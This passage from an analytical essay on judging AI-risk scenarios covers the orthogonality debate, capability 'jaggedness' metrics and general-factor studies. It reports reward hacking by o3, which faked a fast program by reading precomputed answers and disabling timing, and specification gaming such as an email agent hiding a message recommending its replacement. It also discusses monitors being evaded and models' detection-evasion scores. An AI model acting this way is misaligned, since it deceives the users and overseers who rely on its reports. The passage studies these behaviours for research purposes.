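Language models have made part of this dispute less hypothetical. Current models can explain why people would not want to live in jars. Some critics have taken this as evidence that MIRI was wrong, because they read its older writing as predicting that machines would struggle to understand human values.

Yudkowsky rejects that reading. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an old essay about a mindless time machine that gets your mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up. In it he says the essay was about how much information it would take to make a superintelligence want the right things, not about what a superintelligence could predict or understand. The emails support him, since in 2006 he told Hibbard that a superintelligence could of course tell smileys from smiles.

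The models' understanding may still weaken a different part of the older arguments. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, have in mind an AI with a utility function, a formula that gives every state of the world a value. If people had to write that formula by hand, the complexity of human values would be a huge obstacle. But a model that can judge whether an action fits a user's intentions already has much of the necessary information, long before it is superintelligent. Developers can use such a model to grade another model's behaviour, then train the second model on the grades. That seems to be real progress on the timing problem.

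It doesn't establish that a model trained on the marks will want what the marker understood. The model may learn to want good marks instead. So the models' grasp of human values is strong evidence against scenarios in which the AI misreads a plain request, and some evidence against those in which the designers have no way to describe what they want. It is very little evidence against scenarios in which the AI understands but doesn't care. For those, the useful evidence is how models behave when they know what the user wants and have something to gain by doing otherwise.

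### Models that cheat and know it

Evaluators have found many cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or the setup instead of doing the task. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, described some in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one, METR asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring system had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled part of the timing mechanism so that the program appeared to take almost no time.

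An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the rate was more than 43 times higher, or roughly 30%. On one RE-Bench task the model cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have got the idea of cheating from seeing the whole scoring program, as it could on RE-Bench. Differences in how METR looked for cheating may also explain some of the gap. On HCAST it relied on another model to flag suspicious runs for people to review. On RE-Bench its staff checked runs with unusually high scores, then read every run from the three groups of tasks where those checks had found cheating. METR thinks it may have missed a lot of cheating.

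METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics program fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. The model could give the right answer about the program but had cheated anyway. All ten answers were about one plan, so they are weak evidence of how often the model can tell that it is cheating. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

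METR also tried giving o3 clearer instructions. It added four different ones to one task, ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR admits that this setup was contrived and that o3 may have known this. A model could also treat a test as a game in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge.

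People taking the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few used them.

Some runs don't fit neatly under either ignorance or motive. On one task, METR told models to use only a short list of operations, and they often used others. METR left these runs out of its count because the models may have forgotten the rule. On another task, the agent often looked for a file of answers that didn't exist. METR counted this as cheating, though the agent was also wrong to believe the file existed. This is at least a small precedent for scenarios in which an AI schemes and blunders at the same time.

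*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looks for similar behaviour beyond programming. It calls this behaviour specification gaming, defined as doing something that scores well but that users or developers didn't intend. The paper uses eight settings. A customer service agent can avoid bad ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers. A sales agent short of its quota can record sales that don't count. An email assistant can hide a message recommending its replacement, and a data-entry agent can invent a summary of an article whose file is empty. Two settings use programming problems with one faulty test, and two use multiple-choice questions in which the high-scoring answer is wrong or harmful.

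Every leading model they tested gamed at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did it most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least. The definition also covers innocent mistakes, so we can't tell from these rates whether a model knew better, but some of the experiments bear on that question.

One study varied how long the models could think. If gaming came from misreading the task in haste, more thinking should reduce it. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. However, the two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all.

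In another experiment, researchers told the models exactly which trick to avoid. This is close to the test for plots, with a real model in place of the character. In the sales setting, gaming dropped almost to zero, so those models may not have known the rule, or they may have known it but given it too little weight until they were told. The instruction made much less difference in the programming settings, so ignorance is a poor explanation there. METR's instructions may have failed because they were more general, because o3 was unusually prone to cheating, or because its task was more like the programming settings than the sales one.

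Training had the largest effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% of the starting rate. Averaged over settings, the rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase came from greater ability, because the earlier models often got so little done in the data-entry setting that they had no chance to game it. A scenario's author therefore can't treat all of the increase as a worse propensity.

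Together, the studies make it hard to argue that a machine which understands its users must do what they want, because at least one has done otherwise, apparently on purpose. The studies are much weaker evidence for the kind of AI in a takeover story, which pursues one goal for months and hides it. METR calls the cheating "relatively benign" because the models described their tricks openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. Neither study shows a goal that carries over from one task to the next.

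Stronger systems may or may not keep cheating. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also trying to cheat on a test, so greater ability hadn't stopped the cheating, and its consequences had grown. Developers have commercial reasons to train models not to cheat. However, METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A future model that never visibly cheats might have better motives or might just hide its cheating better, and its score on tests like these wouldn't be enough to tell which.

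### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Some philosophers have made the objection in a more general form that needs no smileys or jars. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for existential risk to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
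3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal.

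Müller and Cannon then apply each meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so an intellect that greatly exceeds ours in nearly every domain should be able to do so too. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that we would lose control. A chess program is far better than any human at finding means to its goal, but it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it needs electricity and that someone could switch it off. They ask why a program that could think that far beyond the game would not also wonder whether winning at chess matters.

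Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. Defenders of the risk argument assume it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and conclude that it should kill everyone to improve its chances. They apparently also assume it can't think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction between what it can and can't think arbitrary.

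Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program can think every thought on the list, but it can consider a statement without coming to accept it. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means more important to the program's own goal, then "some things are more important than winning at Go" is false, and a clever program will reject it.

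According to Häggström, the program can also reflect on its goal, but it needs some standard for judging the alternatives. An AI that wants paperclips might wonder whether it should care about ecosystems instead. It would judge by the number of paperclips, and switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer of them, so it would keep its goal. In some cases, though, the same standard would favor a change. For example, a stronger AI might promise to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip AI changed its goal, and to destroy every paperclip it met otherwise. The paperclip AI would then agree, because it wants more paperclips to exist.

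Häggström admits that this reasoning is partly circular, because it starts from an AI with a stable final goal. The reasoning would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Even then, people might not be safe, because if the true morality required maximising pleasure, an AI that followed it might replace us with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Häggström doubts that all three claims are true but gives that some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it.

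Häggström seems right about the argument's validity, since both premises can use the same meaning of "intelligence". But Müller and Cannon still have a point that matters for scenarios, which is that humans, the only general intelligences anyone has studied closely, do change their goals. Häggström attributes this to people's confusion about what they want, and today's models seem confused in much the same way. A system that disowns cheating in conversation and then cheats doesn't obviously have a single final goal to protect. An author whose scenario relies on an AI protecting its final goal should therefore say when the AI acquired one.

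### Finding a shift of meaning in a scenario

The same slide can happen in a story, where it is harder to notice because the two uses may be fifty pages apart. A reader can find it by underlining each place where "intelligent", "smart", "capable" or "superhuman" explains an event, replacing the word with the specific ability the story has established by then, and rereading the sentence.

Suppose a risk scenario in which an AI solves physics problems better than any human in March, and its makers start calling it superintelligent. In May it talks a minister out of an inspection, which the author explains by saying that a superintelligence can persuade anyone. If we replace "a superintelligence" with the ability that earned the AI that label, the explanation becomes that a system better than any human at physics problems can persuade anyone. The author needs to either give a separate source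 for the persuasive skill or state how skill at physics is linked to persuasion.

Readers should also check whether a critic is describing a lack of understanding or a lack of motive. If an AI can rewire brains but cannot work out what a sentence means, its abilities seem inconsistent, and an author should worry about that. The tension disappears if the AI understands the sentence but does not want what the speaker wanted. Pinker's word "imbecilic" could describe either AI.

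The method also works on the argument that Müller and Cannon examine. If we replace "superintelligent" with a list of skills such as planning, persuasion and hacking, all at a level that people can't resist, the first premise becomes a claim about what an AI with those skills could do to us. The second becomes the claim that such an AI could have more or less any final goal. This removes the ambiguity, but leaves a disagreement about whether planning on that scale brings a tendency to revise one's final goals. That is a causal link like any other, which a scenario's author can state and defend.

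The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals an AI can have. If a story uses it to explain why the AI probably will have a strange goal, the author still needs a reason to think that goal is likely, and that reason has to come from how developers train the system.

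## How uneven the skills of current systems are

Some scenarios require an AI to have a weakness that its goals can't explain. If the AI has to plan brilliantly but see badly, for example, the writer has to argue that a machine could really have that gap in its skills. The best evidence is how uneven the skills of today's systems are and how long their weaknesses last.

In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick recalls coining the term "jagged frontier" with co-authors in 2023 because AI did some work superbly and other work terribly, in ways that didn't match people's sense of what is hard. Researchers now use "jaggedness" to mean unevenness relative to the human pattern of skills. People are uneven too, so a system with the same strengths and weaknesses as people doesn't count as jagged.

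### Measuring jaggedness

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to measure how uneven a model's skills are. For each task that both people and the model have attempted, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide the difference by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average. The result is a z-score, which is 1 if the model did one standard deviation better than the average person and −1 if it did one worse.

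Some z-scores could be enormous, since a model may be thousands of times better than people at a task. The method therefore cuts off anything beyond a limit, C:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's score on task i, μᵢ and σᵢ are the human average and standard deviation, and C might be 3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

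J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

J is 0 when the model is equally far from the human average on every task, even if it is terrible at all of them. J can't be larger than C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. The tests are AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples.

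| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME score (human average 6.24, standard deviation 3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| z-score, mathematics | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score (human average 64.2%, standard deviation 22.8) | 41% | 75% |
| z-score, visual reasoning | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the gap is 3.01, which gives a J of about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better at mathematics and much better at the puzzles, which narrowed the gap and lowered J by about 0.6, so its skills are more even by this measure.

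Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration, and the tests' maximum scores limit what we can conclude from them. A perfect score is a z-score of 2.50 on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, because the average person is closer to the top of the puzzle test. A model with perfect scores on both would therefore have a J of 0.47 and look slightly jagged. Being able to solve harder mathematics problems than those on AIME would not raise its mathematics score.

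The choice of tasks and the choice of people to compare with matter as much. If we added three more mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a z-score of 1.99, J would drop from 1.50 to 1.20 without any change in the model. The AIME average comes from people who are good at mathematics. If we compared the model with ordinary adults instead, and they averaged one correct answer with a standard deviation of 1.5 (invented figures), its z-score in mathematics would be 8.1, and J would be 4.58 without clipping or 2.01 with C set at 3.

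Something similar happens to published scores. On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, 61 on the Intelligence Index, the testing firm's combined score over many tests. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index that dropped a set of science questions models had mastered and added office projects that would take people several weeks. By the end of the month, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) listed GPT-6 Astra at 53.

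J also doesn't show which skill lags behind. A high J doesn't support a story about an AI that is superb at hacking and hopeless at geography, because the high value might come from chess and drawing. To support that story, the author needs the separate z-scores on relevant tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest drawing the tasks from psychologists' categories of mental ability, from lists of practical skills or from what people actually use AI for. The abilities and weaknesses that a scenario's plot requires already provide a better list.

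### What evaluators found in late 2026

The starkest recent contrast between models is in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether a model could break into a well-designed system by itself. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), nobody planted a route for the models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

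GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, in a median of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its runs that finished, in a median of 42.6 hours and at a median cost of $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulated networks.

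These results don't show what the public can do with the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 61 on Artificial Analysis's index in early September. That score alone gave no reason to expect that one would succeed every time at Zero Energy and the other never would. The difference in underlying skill may still be small. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on shorter exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%. Small differences compound over the steps of an attack, as they do over the steps of a story. A model that completed each of ten steps 85% of the time, with no second tries, would complete the whole attack only about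 20% of the time.

Irregular also found a weakness within the same field. On exercises in avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Nobody was watching in the Zero Energy test, so a model could do very well on it without this skill. Zero Energy, like the Hugging Face incident, is therefore poor evidence that an AI could stay hidden for months, as Sable does.

Irregular's September report adds that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". By December, the same model had beaten a network that Constantin describes as hardened. The two groups probably meant different things by "hardened", so "cannot beat hardened targets" is too vague to go on a list of required weaknesses.

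A model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and records how often they guess instead of admitting that they don't know. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy of any model but guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

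Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58 correctly, gets about 5 wrong and declines the other 37. A model with the same knowledge and GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of guessing would get about 25 wrong. This large difference between systems of similar overall strength matters for scenarios in which an AI acts on a confident mistake. But a high rate of guessing may be a propensity rather than an inability, since a model might be able to tell that it is unsure and guess anyway, much as o3 could recognise its own cheating.

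GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That test has 50 problems that would take most mathematicians several weeks. In the same autumn, the model guessed on half the factual questions it couldn't answer and managed about half of the exercises in avoiding detection. If a scenario writer had given an AI this profile in 2020, readers would probably have called it inconsistent.

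The unevenness is milder for long projects. Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index in October but had an Elo score of 1609 on Artificial Analysis's office projects, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1678. That gap means Kimi would win about 60% of comparisons against Carbon. Carbon is therefore somewhat worse at such projects than at other things, but far from incapable of them.

Physical tasks are becoming a poor example of what language models can't do. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on Artificial Analysis's early robotics test, and the firm is adding harder tasks because the leading models can now do most of the basic ones. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a score of 41% on another robotics test, Ember-0, up from a previous best of 20% but still less than half. A scenario author could reasonably include a weakness at physical work in late 2026, but would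 need a reason to keep it in 2029.

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. "We thought those days were behind us", he writes. This is weak evidence against the earlier conclusion that language models make stories about AIs misreading requests implausible. However, the complaint is one reviewer's summary of mostly negative user reactions. He also describes a model that is very good at pleasing an AI grader, which looks more like a problem of motive than of skill. On a test he quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored four times as high as any earlier model for behaviour such as asking permission before it acted and not leaking personal data.

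### Where the unevenness comes from

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Toner gives several causes of this unevenness. The best supported is that some work is easier to check. Developers improve models by rewarding good answers, so progress is fastest where a computer can tell good answers from bad ones, as in mathematics and programming. Business strategy is harder to check because it can take years to find out whether a strategy was good. Toner's more everyday example is arranging a summer of camps for several children with different friends, where it is hard even to define the reward.

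The results fit this theory quite well, since mathematics and breaking into computers are both easy to check and models are very strong at both. But this doesn't prove the theory, because mathematics and code are also plentiful in the text that models learn from, and developers have commercial reasons to work on them. Morris and colleagues say only that training on checkable rewards may increase jaggedness, and they propose testing this by measuring J at different stages of training. Evasion is harder for the theory to explain, because a program can easily record whether an alarm went off, yet the score hardly changed from one model to the next.

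A checkable reward can also create a weakness. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a correct answer earns a point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing gains 0.3 points on average. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, guessing loses 0.4 points on average. A developer who used the first scoring rule would train a model to guess, even if every answer in the training set could be checked perfectly. This might explain the differences between Google's models and OpenAI's, but that is speculation about how the two companies train them.

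Skills are also uneven because some tasks depend on information that models don't have. Toner describes a colleague who manages research money at Georgetown University, a job that involves several awkward websites, guidance documents that may be out of date, and knowing whom to phone for an exception. Very little of that is in any text a model could read, whereas a codebase is already text that a programmer can paste in.

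The evidence here is mostly examples like Toner's. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides a measured case. By then models were beating people with PhDs by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions, but they struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. They could find the right sequences in online databases and then fail to join them in the right order. Knowing a great deal about biology didn't give them every skill in it. Missing text can't be the whole explanation, because the models had the information they needed.

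Mollick puts more weight on memory. A language model doesn't permanently learn from the tasks it does, so it may start the hundredth week of a job with no more information about it than it had in the first. AI companies are trying to fix this, which Mollick thinks may be harder than they expect. The effect on performance is less certain than the limitation itself, because files and notes can partly substitute for memory. The office projects that Artificial Analysis uses come with thousands of files. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by giving Sable a long-term memory at the start, a capability assumption that readers could easily miss.

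Toner's remaining causes depend on the setting, namely whether the work is physical and whether an opponent is involved. Nobody is trying to trick the AI a chemist uses in the lab, but an army's opponents will try to trick its AI. An AI could therefore perform very well in the lab and badly in the field, even if its underlying skill is the same.

### Whether a blind spot would last

Many people expect the gaps to close. Mollick describes a widely shared picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo, in which AI's abilities keep growing while human abilities stay roughly the same. On this view, AI may always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but it will eventually be better than people at both.

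This is a good argument, and J helps clarify what it does and doesn't establish. A future model might have z-scores of 5 in one skill and 2 in another. Without clipping, its J would be 1.5, making it about as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it would have no weakness that a human opponent could exploit, because even its worse skill would be well above average. Models could therefore stay jagged indefinitely even as every weakness relative to humans disappeared. Clipping at 3 would turn the 5 into a 3 and lower J to 0.5. A researcher who tracked only the clipped index might conclude that models were becoming more even when their scores had only reached the limit.

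Another argument that AI's skills will even out is that AI will automate AI research and then improve whatever it is bad at. Morris and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself any skill it lacked, though they expect jaggedness to last. The stronger version is true by definition, like Harms's claim about "sufficiently advanced" AI. Anyone writing a scenario still has to specify when the AI reaches that point, and until then it has gaps in its skills.

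Toner concentrates on the period before AI is better than people at nearly everything. Even if AI eventually reaches that point, the order in which skills arrive, and the time between them, may determine what happens along the way. Toner compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will even out eventually, but for a long time the box is full of swirls, and little evening out would be visible from inside one of them. Toner acknowledges that people who expect AI's skills to even out might be right.

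Mollick replies to Pueyo that the frontier may be jagged enough for AI to be superhuman in many areas without ever covering everything people do, particularly if the problem of memory proves hard to solve. That is possible, but it is a prediction about one unsolved engineering problem, and several similar predictions have turned out wrong. Morris and colleagues recall that in 2020 GPT-3 handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Visual puzzles have followed a similar course, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring well below the human average on ARC-AGI-1 and its successor scoring above it. In November 2026 Samuel Albanie, one of Morris's co-authors, declared the third version of the test "dead" in a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

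Other weaknesses have lasted much longer. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in 1988 that machines found high-level reasoning easier than basic perception, and robotics is only now catching up. The weakness at evasion hardly changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, although their results on Zero Energy were at opposite extremes. The rate of guessing by OpenAI's models even rose from 50% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

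New models can also be worse than their predecessors in some ways. The rate of guessing rose from 4% in Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 11% in Gemini 4 Carbon, while the share of questions answered correctly rose by ten percentage points. GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it left out key facts more often. These are small cases, but they show why the assumption that the next version will fix a weakness needs support.

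Some people argue more generally that blind spots will persist because even a superintelligence will make mistakes, given limited time, incomplete information and instruments that sometimes fail. If it makes a million decisions a day and gets one in a hundred thousand wrong, it will make ten mistakes a day. This seems right, and it is enough to support a scenario that depends on one piece of bad luck, but not one that depends on a blind spot, which is a mistake the AI keeps making. Occasional error can explain why a superhuman chess player loses a game, but not why it loses every game to the same four-move trap.

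### Asking who would repair it

This suggests that if a scenario needs its AI to stay bad at something, its author must explain why neither the developer nor the AI fixes the weakness.

Suppose an AI runs a country's freight for two years while secretly gathering power, and rebels then defeat it with forged customs forms, which it has never been able to recognise. This is hard to believe because smugglers would have found the weakness in the first month. The AI would have noticed cargo going missing, the government would have complained, and the developer would have had thousands of examples to train on. The story would be far easier to believe if the rebels invented a new kind of forgery on the last day, because the AI would only have to be unprepared for it, not to have missed forgeries for two years.

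The most believable reason for a developer to leave a weakness unfixed is that nothing has revealed it. A missile warning system that mistakes sunlight for a launch might encounter the combination of sun and cloud that triggers the error only once in twenty years. Before then, the developer won't fix the error unless a test happens to include that combination. It is much harder to defend the assumption that weaknesses in everyday work will go unfixed, because users complain about them and rival companies advertise that they have solved them.

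A weakness can also persist because an opponent keeps working to exploit it. In its 2025 report, AISI says it found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But for certain kinds of harmful request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. Developers were repairing the weakness while attackers found new versions of it. A scenario in which people repeatedly trick an AI is consistent with that pattern only if they keep inventing new tricks rather than reusing the same one.

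People other than the developer may also be able to fix a weakness. AISI found that software built around a model, such as programs that divide up a task and supply tools, raised success rates on a programming test by almost 40% at the peak in late 2024. Similarly, an AI that can't do arithmetic can use a calculator. The system people use may therefore lack a weakness that the model has, so a scenario should specify whether it is describing the model or the system.

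The AI has to notice the weakness, have some reason to remove it and be able to do so. Noticing isn't automatic. Toner describes an experiment in which AI models competed to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini wrote a blog post about what it took to be technical faults in its shop, including a button that didn't respond, without realizing that nearly all of them came from its clicking in the wrong place. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a system that guesses when it doesn't know something could plausibly miss its own faults.

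An AI might also notice a weakness and choose not to fix it. Sable, for example, decides against making itself smarter because the change might alter its goals. This explanation satisfies the check, but only for fixes that carry such a risk, so it wouldn't explain why Sable failed to look up customs forms.

A scenario author's explanation for an AI's weakness has to fit the AI's other capabilities. If an AI can design its own successor in a week, it is hard to believe that an ordinary weakness was too difficult to fix. If the AI is good at finding flaws in other people's software, the author should explain why it never examines its own. The more a scenario relies on self-improvement, the fewer lasting weaknesses its AI can have without a specific reason for each.

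Morris and colleagues argue that a system with very uneven skills may be less likely to escape human control, since a complicated plan draws on many skills and people would have to supply the ones it lacks. They also see a danger in a system that is superhuman in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to foresee the effects of its actions. Both can be true, but they apply to different scenarios. A narrow system could easily cause an accident in its own field. If a scenario has it running a three-year conspiracy, the scenario's author needs to identify the people who supply the missing skills and explain why they agree to help.

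Hopeful scenarios need the same check. Suppose humanity survives in one because monitors always catch an AI that tries to hide. GPT-6 Astra's 52% on evasion gives that scenario some support in late 2026, though a model that succeeds half the time will not always be caught. If the scenario continues to 2030, its author assumes that four years of training, by developers and perhaps by the AI itself, will leave that score roughly unchanged.

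## Which abilities rise together, and how that changes a scenario's probability

An AI can be very strong at one skill and weak at another, as today's models are, but that doesn't establish how likely a particular combination is. If skill at hacking nearly always comes with skill at conversation, a scenario whose AI has both skills is much more likely than a scenario whose AI has only one of them.

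Psychologists have studied which mental abilities rise together in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor accounts for much of the pattern. Researchers now apply similar statistical methods to AI models.

### How to look for a general factor

Researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, or standard test. They put all the columns on the same scale, then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum captures nearly all the variation in the table if the benchmarks all rank the models the same way, and little more than one column's share if the benchmarks are unrelated.

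Suppose there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation, r. The first component's share of the variation is then:

share = [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

If twelve benchmarks all correlate equally with one another, the first principal component explains 8% of the variance when the correlation is 0, 54% when it is 0.5 and 82% when it is 0.8. A large first component therefore mostly means that the average correlation is high.

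Factor analysis begins with a guess about where the scores come from:

score on benchmark i = λᵢ × g + eᵢ

Here g is the model's level on the general factor, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly benchmark i depends on it, and eᵢ is everything specific to that benchmark. If g is the only thing two benchmarks share, their correlation should be the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Researchers look for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and add a second or third factor if one factor leaves too much of the correlation unexplained.

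Percentages from the two methods aren't comparable, because principal component analysis divides up all the variation in the scores, while factor analysis divides up only the variation that benchmarks share. Neither method identifies the general factor, which could be something like intelligence, or the size of the developer's budget.

### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the performance of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling, which covers tasks such as completing sentences. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that comprehension accounted for the most shared variation (33%) and that its correlation with reasoning was only 0.51. Given these early results, it would not have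 been very surprising to find a model that understood text well but reasoned badly.

The general factor looked stronger in larger samples. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used 591 models and twelve tests, and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. A weaker second factor covered reading, writing and knowledge of particular subjects. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) kept several principal components instead of one and used them to predict how models would perform on other tasks, including acting as agents.

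More recent analyses mostly agree that one dimension dominates. They include *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of total variance in the largest dimension |
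|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About half |

The 90% comes from a few models on a few well-known tests. Epoch AI's lower figure may reflect a more varied set of tests, which includes computer games, computer-aided design and office work. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

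Zhu's analysis is the most careful of these because Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the data came in. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026. To decide how many factors were real, Zhu compared the size of each with the size that random numbers would produce. The first factor measured 9.53, well above its threshold of 1.79. The second failed the test because it measured 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57.

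Zhu also tested whether four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use measure something separate, and found that they didn't form a factor of their own. But when Zhu hid each of them in turn and predicted it from the other benchmarks, three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a simple average. That advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. A single number is therefore enough to predict most of how a model will rank on these tests, though additional factors probably add a little.

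### What one number misses

Epoch AI found a second dimension, though its statistical significance was borderline. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents, for example in a simulated office, and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as Claude, and the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's.

The general factor also leaves some more specific differences between abilities unexplained. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between tests of coding and of hard general knowledge. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) accepts a general factor but finds that, after accounting for it, models that do better on a test of common sense tend to do worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. This is a small example of one skill coming at the expense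 of another. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks and found a creativity factor that remained after accounting for reasoning ability.

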